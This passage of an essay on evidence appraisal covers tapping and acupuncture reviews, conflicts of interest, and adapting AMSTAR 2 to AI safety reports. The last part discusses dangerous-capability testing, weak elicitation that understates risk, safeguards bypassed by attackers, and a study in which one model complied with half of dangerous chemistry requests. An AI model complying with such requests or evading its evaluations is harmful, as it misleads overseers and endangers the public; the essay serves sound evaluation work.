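Feinstein (2025), in *How tapping works*, concedes that earlier reviews did not fully meet Tolin's criteria, citing the paper by Boness and colleagues. He argues that newer meta-analyses are more rigorous, but lists weaknesses they share: reliance on patients' own reports of outcomes, comparison with waiting lists rather than active treatments, a risk of bias in the choice of studies, and small numbers. He also notes that, as Tolin and colleagues admit, their criteria can exclude an effective therapy just because nobody has reviewed it well. This is a fair point against treating a poor review as evidence that a therapy doesn't work.

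One of the newer meta-analyses, *Effectiveness of Emotional Freedom Techniques in Alleviating Symptoms* (2025), covers 13 studies with 621 patients. Chen, Chao and colleagues, who work at hospitals and universities in Taiwan, found that symptoms of post-traumatic stress fell by 0.90 standard deviations from before treatment to after, that EFT outperformed the control groups by 2.11 standard deviations, and that the improvement lasted up to three months.

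The first two figures are hard to reconcile. If they came from the same trials and used the same standard deviations, the control patients must have got much worse. But in the four trials in Stapleton and colleagues' comparison with no treatment, usual care or a waiting list, the control patients hardly changed. Chen and colleagues may have used different sets of studies for the two figures, or different standard deviations. The before-and-after result is also less than a third of the 2.96 that Sebastian and Nelms reported in 2017. An appraiser using AMSTAR 2 would raise these questions under the items on pooling and on differing results.

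Feinstein's other argument relies on individual trials rather than reviews. He cites a database of about 300 clinical trials of tapping, kept by the Association for Comprehensive Energy Psychology. More than 99% of the trials found a significant improvement on at least one measure. He also quotes Cochrane's handbook on how several imperfect studies can strengthen the evidence if they agree. *Theoretical and clinical insights into the psychological mechanisms and active ingredients* (2026), a more recent paper on EFT, calls the 99% figure remarkable.

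The high rate of positive results is remarkable, but it doesn't help the case for EFT much. The database has 97 randomised trials in English. If EFT works and each trial had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, about 19 of them should have missed it. Part of the explanation is that a study counts as a success if one measure among several improves. Many of the studies that aren't randomised trials have no control group, and people who seek help when they feel at their worst often improve anyway. Feinstein accepts that unpublished failures may also play a part. He adds that the effects held up after a statistical correction for this, but that correction can't remove biases within the published trials.

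Agreement between studies is persuasive when their weaknesses differ. When they share weaknesses, there is a limit to what more studies can add, which a standard formula from probability makes clear:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true / chance of this evidence if it is false)

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that shared biases would produce such a record even if the choice of tapping points made no difference. The fraction can then be no higher than 10, whether there are 30 trials or 300. A reader who started out 1% confident that the points matter should end up at most about 9% confident. These numbers are invented, and a supporter would start out more confident, but shared biases limit the fraction whatever the exact numbers are. Only trials without those biases can raise the limit.

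Feinstein describes three attempts at such a trial, in which one group tapped on acupuncture points and another on "sham" points elsewhere on the body. The participants were teachers at risk of burnout, veterans, and women with depression after the menopause, and each time the group using the real points did better. This design directly addresses whether the points matter, but Feinstein acknowledges that one or more of the three had small samples, weak randomisation, researchers who may have favoured EFT, or different instructions for the two groups.

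### Acupuncture, inside and outside Cochrane

Acupuncture itself has far more reviews, so the ratings can show whether the trouble with tapping is unusual. Ho, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *Low methodological quality of systematic reviews on acupuncture*, rated 106 reviews published between January 2018 and March 2020. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The quality of Cochrane systematic reviews of acupuncture*, rated the 50 that Cochrane had published up to June 2019. Meng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Acupuncture and Moxibustion for Poststroke Depression*, rated 24 reviews on depression after a stroke. (Moxibustion is the burning of herbs over the skin.)

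| Appraisal | Reviews | High | Moderate | Low | Critically low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 106 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 99 |
| Ji and colleagues | 50 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 2 |
| Meng and colleagues | 24 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 22 |

Of the 106 reviews in the sample, 94% failed on the list of excluded studies, 94% on the methods of pooling, 78% on publication bias and 60% on the protocol. Only 3% failed on the search, and 93% earned a "partial yes", so the statement in the study's summary that only 4% searched comprehensively sounds worse than it is. Most reviewers assessed the risk of bias in their trials (92%) and took it into account in their discussion (74%).

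In that sample, 98% of the reviews passed the item on the reviewers' own conflicts of interest, but only 4% reported who had funded the trials. The Cochrane reviews earned better ratings overall, but only 48% of them passed the item on reviewers' conflicts. Some of the Cochrane reviews date from 2002 and the years after, when fewer reviewers declared their conflicts. The two teams may also have interpreted the item differently, since appraisers often disagree on it.

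The Cochrane reviewers found the evidence insufficient in 32 of the 50 reviews and potentially favourable in ten. Seven reviews were positive, including those on migraine, tension headache, and nausea after surgery, and one was negative. In contrast, 21 of the 24 reviews on depression after a stroke favoured acupuncture. The two groups cover different conditions, so this difference is weak evidence that careful reviewers find less benefit, and the ratings within each group don't support that idea very well either.

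Of the eight Cochrane reviews rated "high", one was positive, one reported potential benefit, and six found the evidence insufficient. The proportions were similar across all 50. Among the reviews on depression after a stroke, 20 of the 21 favourable ones were rated "critically low", but so were two of the other three. Of the two rated "low", one favoured scalp acupuncture over conventional medicine, while the other found no significant difference in the severity of depression between electroacupuncture and antidepressants.

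The quality of the trials is a bigger obstacle for acupuncture after a stroke. The 24 reviews drew on 222 different trials. Meng and colleagues reassessed these and rated 46 at high risk of bias and the other 176 as raising some concerns. Because none was at low risk, even a perfect review of these trials could not have reached a firm favourable conclusion. The overview has its own faults. For example, its list of comparison treatments expands "UC" as ulcerative colitis, when it almost certainly stands for "usual care".

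### What a rating can prove

A "critically low" rating is evidence that a review is flawed, not that the treatment doesn't work. Boness and colleagues showed that three meta-analyses were poor support for EFT. To show that EFT doesn't work, they would have needed good trials in which it did no better than a suitable comparison.

Low ratings are also too common to show that a treatment is bad. In the samples described earlier, 73% of the mixed reviews were rated low or critically low. The heart-failure reviews did even worse than the acupuncture reviews, but this doesn't mean that heart-failure drugs work less well than acupuncture.

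The lowest rating reveals little about whether a treatment works. Suppose appraisers give it to 90% of reviews of effective treatments and 95% of reviews of useless ones. By the same formula, a reader who thought a treatment equally likely to work or not would lower that estimate from 50% to about 49% on learning of the rating. But the reader should now mostly disregard the review's favourable conclusion. For EFT, that means relying on the individual trials and whatever the reader already had reason to believe about tapping.

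Even a careful review that earns a high AMSTAR 2 rating can reach a false conclusion if its trials share a bias that the usual checks miss. AMSTAR 2 has no item on prior plausibility, meaning how likely a claim was before anyone ran a trial.

Homeopaths make a C12 remedy by diluting a substance by a factor of 100 twelve times, or 10^24 in all. One mole, a standard chemical quantity, contains about 6 × 10^23 molecules, so if they start with one mole, probably none of the original substance is left. Hamre, Glockmann and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy of homoeopathic treatment*, nevertheless concluded that homeopathy has positive effects beyond placebo, and rated the evidence for remedies chosen for the individual patient as high in quality.

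They worked from a registered protocol, had two people independently select the studies and extract the data, and listed all 14 excluded publications with reasons. Most of the reviews in this section fail on the protocol and the list of exclusions. The team included six meta-analyses and judged three to be at low risk of bias, using ROBIS and three AMSTAR 2 items. Five meta-analyses had a result for their full set of trials, and all five favoured homeopathy. Four also had a result for their better trials alone, and in three of these the benefit remained significant. *Randomised placebo-controlled trials of individualised homeopathic treatment* (Mathie, Lloyd and colleagues, 2014) was one of the six. It also kept strictly to a protocol, and its first author was at the British Homeopathic Association.

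Only a full appraisal could establish that Hamre and colleagues' paper deserves a high rating, and AMSTAR 2 fits the paper only loosely because it is a review of reviews. The paper is therefore a likely but unproven example of the problem. Good marks on the protocol and the exclusions don't explain how a remedy with no active ingredient could work, and most scientists would sooner suspect undetected bias in the trials.

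Supporters of homeopathy object that anyone who reasons this way has decided the answer in advance. They would be right if no result could change a critic's mind. A critic can avoid the charge by stating beforehand what evidence would be convincing, such as large trials with registered outcomes run by sceptics, and then accepting the result. Appraisers should still keep their views on plausibility out of the 16 answers, or they will fail reviews for reaching conclusions they find implausible.

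## What a conflict of interest is and what disclosure achieves

A reviewer who rates the risk of bias in his or her own trials, as Dawson Church did for tapping, has a conflict of interest even if it doesn't change any ratings. *Systematic review finds that appraisal tools for medical research studies address conflicts* (Lundh, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2019) uses a definition from the US Institute of Medicine, under which people have a conflict when their circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will have too much influence on their professional judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the work, such as patients' welfare or valid research. Secondary interests, such as money, career and friendship, are usually legitimate and cause trouble only when they carry too much weight.

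Cochrane's (2020) policy for the Cochrane Library defines a conflict of interest differently, as conditions in which a secondary interest does unduly influence judgement, consciously or not. Hardly anyone can prove that such influence happened, and the policy's rules don't require proof, although the definition would if read literally. A payment from a drug's manufacturer counts even if it was for unrelated work, and even if the review comes out against the drug.

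### Bias, fraud and allegiance

Bias can arise without any conflict of interest, for example when researchers with no stake in the result fail to blind the staff who rate patients. A researcher with a large conflict can run an unbiased study. A conflict is a reason to look for bias, and a reader who finds no bias should say so.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's dissertation on disclosure, cites research suggesting that the bias from a conflict of interest is more often unintentional and unconscious than deliberate. Most people picture a conflict as fraud, with a professional knowingly giving bad advice for money. Patients readily accept that conflicts affect doctors in general, but few can imagine that their own doctor is affected. If the influence is mostly unconscious, a researcher's sincere assurance that the money made no difference is weak evidence.

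Intellectual allegiance is commitment to a theory or a treatment. *Response to Adamson et al. (2020)*, a critique of a paper on cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic fatigue, points out that psychotherapy researchers tend to report larger effects for therapies they strongly believe in, and calls for researchers to disclose such loyalties like any other conflict. The same should apply to a therapy's long-standing critics, who also have reputations at stake. But allegiance is harder to regulate than money, because a researcher can sell shares or turn down a fee but can't simply give up a belief. A journal that excluded everyone with firm views on a treatment would also lose most of the people who know it well.

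### Disclosing, managing and barring

A journal can ask people with conflicts of interest to disclose them, or it can restrict what those people do or exclude them. Disclosure is by far the most common response. The usual rule comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 5,400 medical journals require the ICMJE form, on which authors list support for the work itself and any relevant financial relationships in the previous 36 months.

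ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* requires authors to disclose everything that might bias their work or that others might see as biasing it. In the article, authors should name the sponsors, describe the sponsors' role in the design, data, analysis and writing, and state whether they themselves had access to the data. They should avoid contracts that let a sponsor interfere with that access or with their freedom to publish. Deliberately hiding a relationship that the disclosure form covers is misconduct.

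Peer reviewers and editors should withdraw from a paper if they have a conflict of interest, but authors don't have to. A company's employees can run a trial of its drug and write it up, as long as the article makes this clear.

Managing a conflict means limiting what the conflicted person does. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the current PRISMA checklist, gives the example of a review team that stops a member from assessing a trial they helped run. Cochrane requires this and also bars some people from being authors at all.

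| Interest | Cochrane's rule for authors |
|---|---|
| A job with a company that has a financial interest in the topic, now or in the 36 months before the team registers the review | Barred |
| Full or part ownership of such a company, or a relevant patent held or applied for | Barred |
| Shares, speaking or consultancy fees, travel costs, royalties or research money from such a company | Allowed, but not as first or last author, and at least two-thirds of the team must have no financial conflict |
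| Work on a trial that could be in the review | Allowed, but the person cannot set the criteria for including studies, or extract data from or rate that trial |
| Published opinions, clinical work on the topic, or membership of a group with a declared position | Allowed, if declared |

Under Cochrane's rules, a payment of any size counts as a conflict of interest. People who helped run a trial that a company controlled can't be first or last author of a review, and no company with a financial interest in the topic may fund the review. These rules would have kept Church from rating Church's own trials, and an equivalent rule for AI would keep a developer's staff from reviewing the evidence on their own model.

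Other journals rarely go so far. Lundh and colleagues checked 30 leading medical journals and found that 12 had a policy beyond disclosure. The BMJ publishes editorials and similar articles only if their authors have no financial conflicts, and ten other journals exclude authors with certain kinds of financial conflict from writing them. Three journals refuse research funded by the tobacco industry, but apart from that, none of the 30 had a policy for managing conflicts in research papers. Journals apply their strictest rules to opinion pieces, perhaps because these have no methods for readers to examine.

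### What happens when the maker pays

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review led by Andreas Lundh, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 other studies found that the treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 manufacturers' studies did. The reviewers graded the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. They had only four papers on harms and could not tell whether sponsorship affected those results.

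Some of this gap may be innocent, since companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of treatments they expect to work. That wouldn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to agree with the studies' own results (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98).

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry money. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Publishing the full protocol was not associated with more sceptical results, since 90% of the trials with a public protocol were favourable, compared with 84% of those without one.

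The most extreme figures come from Barnes and Bero (1998), *Why review articles on the health-effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions*, which collected 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995. Two trained assessors scored the reviews' quality without knowing the study's hypotheses or who had written the reviews. Thirty-nine reviews concluded that passive smoking was harmless, and authors with links to the tobacco industry had written 29 of them. After the researchers adjusted for quality, peer review, topic and year, a link to the industry was the only factor associated with that conclusion. The odds ratio was 88.4, with a very wide confidence interval of 16.4 to 476.5.

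BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) reported that reviews by industry-linked authors were "88 times more likely" to find no harm, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. The same news item reports that 29 of 31 reviews by linked authors (94%) found no harm, compared with 10 of 75 by others (13%). Linked authors were therefore about seven times as likely to find no harm, which is still a large difference. Barnes and Bero can't tell whether the money changed the authors' minds or the industry chose authors who already agreed with it. The distinction matters little to a reader, because the author's affiliation predicted the conclusion either way. Three-quarters of the articles didn't disclose who had funded them.

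Cochrane's *Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews* (2019) examined the same question in modern reviews of drugs and devices. It combined ten studies covering 1,010 reviews. Reviews with financial conflicts were 1.98 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (1.26 to 3.11), but their numerical results did not clearly differ. In a study of 124 reviews, those with conflicts were if anything less likely to have a statistically favourable result (ratio 0.84, 0.62 to 1.14), and in a set of 14 matched reviews the estimated effects were similar.

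One explanation is that reviewers with conflicts of interest calculate much the same results as other reviewers but describe them more favourably. There is too little evidence on results to be sure, and eight of the ten studies were at high risk of bias, mainly because the reviews with and without conflicts may have differed in other ways. Still, two studies that compared closely matched reviews also found more favourable conclusions where there was a conflict. Readers can guard against an overly favourable description by reading the results before the conclusion.

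Sponsorship doesn't always go with better results. Its influence depends on what the sponsor stands to gain from a particular result. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* looked at animal research on these cholesterol-lowering drugs. Nine of 19 industry-funded studies had favourable results, compared with 18 of 25 studies without industry funding. This difference could be due to chance. However, a company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses money if its animal studies are too optimistic, so at that stage its secondary interest may favour accuracy.

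Much of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Lundh worked on the two Cochrane reviews and the study of appraisal tools, and Lisa Bero worked on the tobacco study and the 2017 review. These researchers have an intellectual interest in showing that conflicts matter, and readers should weigh that interest as they would anyone else's.

### How a sound trial can favour its sponsor

In the 2017 Cochrane review, industry-funded studies did as well as the others on how researchers assigned patients to groups and concealed the assignment, on follow-up, and on selective reporting. They were more often at low risk of bias from poor blinding (ratio 1.25, 1.05 to 1.50). Lundh's team concluded that the standard risk-of-bias tools can't explain the sponsors' advantage.

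Those tools test whether a trial gives a trustworthy answer to its own question. A sponsor can gain an advantage earlier, by choosing the question. In the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), Bero and colleagues list the framing of the question and the design of the study among the ways a sponsor can influence the outcome. There are several such choices:

- **The comparison.** A new drug will look better against a placebo, or against a weak older drug, than against the best existing treatment.
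- **The dose.** Too little of the rival drug makes it look ineffective, and too much gives it extra side effects.
- **The outcome.** A drug may lower blood pressure, which is quick to measure, without preventing strokes, which patients care about more. Researchers call such a stand-in measure a surrogate outcome.
- **The length.** A six-week trial can't detect a harm that takes a year to appear.

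Suppose a new drug helps 55% of patients, and the standard drug helps 60% at its full dose but only 45% at half dose. The new drug's manufacturer pays for a large, properly blinded trial against the half dose. The trial correctly finds that the new drug does better by ten percentage points. The trial could pass every item on a risk-of-bias tool, yet a doctor who relied on it would switch patients to the worse treatment.

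Some researchers therefore argue that funding is just a proxy for such differences in design, and that appraisers should assess the differences directly. Others treat a conflict as a separate bias, because no list of questions will cover everything a sponsor can influence. Lundh and colleagues describe a long argument about this within Cochrane. One study found that 28% of Cochrane reviews included conflicts in their risk-of-bias assessments, although the organisation's handbook advised against it. Under a later edition, reviewers should consider conflicts when they appraise a trial, but not as a separate type of bias.

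Appraisal tools give little help with this. Lundh and colleagues found 27 tools that mention conflicts, each with only one or two short items on them. Most items concern whether the authors disclosed a conflict or had one. Only five tools address whether the conflict could have influenced the study, and they do so in different ways. For example, AMSTAR 2 requires reviewers to explain how they managed their conflicts, while DART requires the exclusion of anyone with a "substantial" conflict but doesn't define the word. Two tools for studies of pain treatments deduct points if industry employees took part.

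A funding statement is more useful for deciding what to check in a trial than for deducting points, since a deduction penalises a fair comparison as much as a rigged one. If the treatment's maker paid for the trial, the appraiser should check whether the rival treatment was the best available, whether its dose was normal, and who chose the outcomes. The appraiser needs to know the field, because the article may present a poor comparison as the obvious one. The usual quality tools work better for reviews than for trials, since the reviews with conflicts of interest in the 2019 Cochrane study tended to be of lower methodological quality as well as more favourable.

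### Whether disclosure helps the people who read it

Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, sets three conditions for disclosure to work: readers must estimate how far the conflict has influenced the adviser, they must correct for that influence, and the disclosure must do no harm of its own. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in an article of the same title, using 147 students and six jars of coins worth between $10.01 and $27.06.

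Advisers examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed its value. The experimenters paid estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for the estimator's accuracy too, and paid the rest more if the estimator guessed too high. For half of these conflicted advisers, the experimenters disclosed the incentive to the estimator in large type under the suggestion.

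| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers more than doubled their exaggeration when they knew that estimators would see the disclosure note. Their suggestions rose by $4, while the gap between suggestion and guess widened by about $2.50. Estimators may therefore have discounted the advice more, but not by enough to offset the increase. They earned less with disclosure ($1.25 a round, against $1.59 without it), though the difference was just short of statistical significance.

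The students' tendency to undervalue the jars complicates the experiment, because inflated advice partly corrected their mistake. The average guess with disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly the true average of $18.16, even though individual guesses were further off. Cain therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses near the university. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. On average, advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,500, while conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. The effects on earnings were similar to those in the first experiment.

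Cain and colleagues propose two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may expect estimators to discount their advice, and exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading people who have been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on both mechanisms.

Readers have trouble using a disclosure partly because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, after showing them a number that was 50% too high or too low. Some students also read that the number came from a person who wanted their answer to be artificially high. The warnings made no measurable difference, and answers still moved towards the number.

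Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that it works best in experiments where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. That is plausible, though Cain is defending an earlier finding. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

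Unlike these advisers, medical authors don't earn more each time a reader overestimates something, and editors and peer reviewers can object if they exaggerate. Trials with doctors are therefore a better guide to how disclosure works in journals, although they test only how readers respond, not whether authors exaggerate more when they disclose a conflict.

Two such trials found that doctors react to disclosure. In the earlier trial, the BMJ's *Does declaration of competing interests affect readers' perceptions?*, readers rated a paper on pain from herpes as less valid and believable if its authors worked for a fictitious drug company rather than a clinic. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, gave 269 specialists in internal medicine abstracts about three invented drugs and varied both the quality of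 the trial and the funder. The doctors recognised the better trials, but at every level of quality they had less confidence in industry-funded trials and were less willing to prescribe the drug. According to NEJM Clinician, they had the most confidence in trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

Two other studies found little or no effect. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues showed French general practitioners real abstracts with and without statements on funding and conflicts, and found no evidence of a large change in their confidence (*Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*). Schroter, Pakpoor and colleagues had 749 British doctors read an article on gout or dyspepsia with one of four conflict statements (*Effect of Different Financial Competing Interest Statements on Readers' Perceptions*). The doctors' confidence in the article was about the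 same whichever statement they saw.

The difference may be due to what the doctors knew. In Kesselheim and colleagues' trial, they knew that the study was about funding and could give the answer they thought a careful doctor should. The French doctors did not know their study's purpose, and each British doctor read only one article, so nothing drew their attention to the statement.

John and colleagues avoided this problem by running their trial inside a working journal, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. From June 2014 to January 2018, 838 peer reviewers assessed 1,480 manuscripts. The researchers sent the authors' disclosures to about half the reviewers of each manuscript and withheld them from the rest, so that ratings of the same manuscript could be compared. Reviewers rated manuscripts from 1 to 5, averaging 2.74 with the disclosures and 2.70 without. For manuscripts whose authors had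 declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 with the disclosures and 2.85 without, a difference of 0.11 in the authors' favour (interval −0.05 to 0.26).

The trial was large enough to detect a change of 0.4 points, the smallest the journal's editors had said would affect their decisions. Of the reviewers who received the information and answered a later survey, 78% remembered it, so reviewers hadn't simply missed it. Reviewers also strongly believed they could correct for a conflict once they knew about it.

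A lack of change doesn't prove that the reviewers were wrong. Many of the declared interests were grants from governments, universities or charities, which may not have called for a lower score. But the averages were also close for the 115 manuscripts with commercial funding (2.88 and 2.85), and the interval (−0.24 to 0.30) excludes a drop of 0.4. The trial covered only one journal, and the researchers didn't analyse the reviewers' comments. A likely reason for the result is that nobody tells reviewers what to do with a disclosure. There is no agreement on whether they should reject the paper, examine the methods more closely or consult another expert.

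Disclosure may have other benefits. Editors see many more papers than any one reviewer, so they may make better use of disclosures. Authors who know they will have to declare a payment may decide not to take it. Disclosure also helps researchers compare sponsored studies with others, as the Cochrane reviewers did.

All of this assumes that authors disclose what they should. *Conflicts of interest and industry funding declared in systematic reviews of interventions* reports that in 2019, authors declared personal financial conflicts in 50% of Cochrane reviews on six common conditions, but in only 16% of those in other journals. Cochrane has the strictest rules, so its reviews are unlikely to have conflicts three times as often. More likely, many authors elsewhere don't declare their conflicts.

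### When the reader cannot check the data

Many people object that a conflict of interest has no bearing on whether an argument is sound. A valid proof is still valid if a tobacco company publishes it, and rejecting it because of its source is a fallacy. Kesselheim and colleagues were uneasy that doctors had marked down large, well-designed trials. They thought a trial's rigour should count for more than its funding, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health-law centre at Harvard. The *New England Journal of Medicine* ran their study with an editorial called "Believe the data", but *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), on the journal's own blog, took the doctors' side.

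The objection is correct for anything that the reader can check in full, such as a mathematical proof. A trial report can't be checked in full. Readers have to trust that the researchers collected the data as described, that they didn't drop inconvenient patients, and that no failed trial went unpublished. It is therefore reasonable to ask what the researchers stand to gain.

The formula for updating odds in the previous section shows roughly how much this should matter. Suppose that independent researchers would report success 90% of the time if a drug works and 30% of the time if it doesn't, while the manufacturer would do so 98% and 60% of the time. A reader who starts at 50% should move to 75% after a favourable report from the independent team, but only to 62% after one from the manufacturer. An unfavourable report from the manufacturer should lower the estimate to about 5%, against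 12.5% for one from the independent team, because the manufacturer had more reason to avoid it. Under these invented figures, a favourable report from a conflicted author is weaker evidence, but still evidence. Ignoring such reports would discard much of the evidence in medicine, where industry funds about two-thirds of drug trials.

The discount should shrink as readers can check more. A registered protocol lets them see whether the outcomes changed, and open data let them repeat the analysis, but neither would reveal that the rival drug's dose was too low unless someone thought to check it. Access to data is often poor. Of the 409 highly cited trials with industry funding, only five were recorded as having data available to others. The other 404 offered either no access or some other route to the data.

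*Negative pressure wound therapy* describes a worse case. In this treatment, doctors seal a wound under a dressing and apply suction. One manufacturer had sponsored about two-thirds of the randomised trials, and reviewers couldn't get unpublished results. The available data were too limited to show what effect the sponsorship had. Advice to believe the data doesn't help a reader who has only the data that the sponsor chose to publish.

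## Which AMSTAR 2 items carry over to a safety report

People who read a system card usually see only the results the developer chose to publish. Medical reviewers can be just as selective, and much of AMSTAR 2 checks their choices, from the question they asked to the wording of the conclusion. Developers make similar choices when they test a model, so six of the 16 items carry over with little more than a change of vocabulary. Eight need rewriting, and two lose most of their purpose.

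| AMSTAR 2 item | Status | What an appraiser would look for in a safety report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | Carries over | The model version, its safeguards, the threat, the comparison and the measure |
| 2. Protocol | Carries over | Methods and thresholds that the developer wrote down before testing |
| 3. Study designs | Rewritten | Reasons for using quizzes, long tasks, exercises with people or simulated attacks |
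| 4. Search | Rewritten | Coverage of known threats and of outsiders' findings |
| 5. Selection of studies | Rewritten | A second person who checks the choice of tests |
| 6. Data extraction | Rewritten | A second person who regrades a sample of the model's answers |
| 7. Excluded studies | Carries over | A list of the tests, model variants and runs left out, with reasons |
| 8. Included studies | Carries over | The number of questions and attempts, the tools, and the time or computing budget |
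| 9. Risk of bias | Rewritten | Checks for weak elicitation, questions seen in training, faulty graders and missing human baselines |
| 10. Funding of the studies | Rewritten | Who ran each test and who paid for it |
| 11. Meta-analysis | Falls away | Nothing, unless the developer averages its results |
| 12. Effect of bias on the pooled result | Rewritten | An estimate of how far a known weakness could change a score |
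| 13. Bias in the interpretation | Carries over | Conclusions that reflect the tests' weaknesses |
| 14. Differing results | Carries over | An explanation when tests of the same danger disagree |
| 15. Publication bias | Falls away | Nothing separate, since item 7 covers missing results |
| 16. Reviewers' conflicts of interest | Rewritten | How the developer limits the influence of its obvious interest in release |

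### When a low score is the favourable result

In a typical drug trial, the sponsor hopes to find a large benefit. Careless work, such as recording pain inaccurately or letting half the patients forget their pills, tends to make a real benefit look smaller or disappear, so the sponsor has a reason to run the trial well. In a test for dangerous abilities, the developer hopes for a low score. Confusing instructions, missing tools and too little time all lower the score, so careless work favours the developer. This can happen without bad intent, because staff who get the result they hoped for have less reason to look for a mistake.

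Medicine has the same problem with side effects, which a drug's manufacturer would also prefer not to find. But AMSTAR 2 has no item on the direction of an error, so anyone who adapts it should check whether each fault would have raised or lowered the score. If a fault makes a model look more dangerous than it is, the fault does little to undermine a conclusion that the model is safe.

The number of attempts matters for a similar reason. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no successes (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), and even with 60 attempts the chance is about 5%. A finding of "no successes" is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, especially since a determined attacker may make hundreds.

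### The model version and its safeguards

Item 1 needs more care in a safety report than in a medical review because a model's name can cover several versions and several sets of protections, whereas a drug's name normally refers to the same substance in every trial.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, are one model with different safeguards. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic put both configurations in one table of scores for the first time with this release. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line computer work, because its cybersecurity filters interfered with tasks that had nothing to do with cyberattacks. In July, a filter on the earlier Fable 5 had been passing the hardest tasks to an older model, and users complained that Fable 5 had got worse, although the model itself had not changed.

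Customers mostly need the scores with safeguards on, which Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives unless otherwise noted. For dangerous abilities, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should report results both before and after they apply safeguards. The first set shows what an attacker could get by stealing the model or bypassing its protections, and the second shows whether those protections work.

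Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models. They first asked the models multiple-choice chemistry questions related to weapons but mild enough not to trigger refusals. Then they rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
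| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The quiz alone can't separate GPT-4o from o1, and the dangerous requests alone can't separate o1 from the two models that knew less. That second difference would matter if somebody got around o1's safeguards. This is a demonstration, not a safety assessment. The researchers used mild questions because they had no access to unprotected models, and answering quiz questions well is far from producing a working weapon. They also call their cut-offs (60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance) arbitrary.

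Developers' practice varied when Bowen and colleagues wrote. OpenAI had published both kinds of result for o1. Anthropic had published results from "low-refusal" models without clearly defining the term, and Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the protected model. Some later testing has been more thorough. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with full protections, with the separate biological filters off, and in an unreleased version with no biological safeguards. The underlying model was the same each time, so SecureBio could tell which layer of protection had the gap it found.

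The question should also include a comparison, such as what the same attacker could do with a search engine. It should set a time limit too, because a model that fails at a task in ten minutes may succeed in a day. Shea and colleagues similarly recommend adding a time frame to a review's question when an effect takes a while to appear.

### Thresholds set before testing

A developer that gets a score of 0.78 can decide afterwards that only 0.80 would have been worrying. To prevent this, a protocol for a safety report would list the tests, their settings, the number of attempts and the results that would change the conclusion. Shea and colleagues also want independent verification of a review's protocol. For a developer, it could be enough to have an outsider confirm when the company wrote the protocol.

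In its GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI separates the tests it used to assess whether the model had reached its "High" or "Critical" levels of biological ability from "additional informational assessments". Trial researchers similarly separate the primary outcome, which decides whether a treatment worked, from secondary outcomes. The separation protects readers only if the developer makes it before it has the results, because otherwise it could move an alarming test into the informational group.

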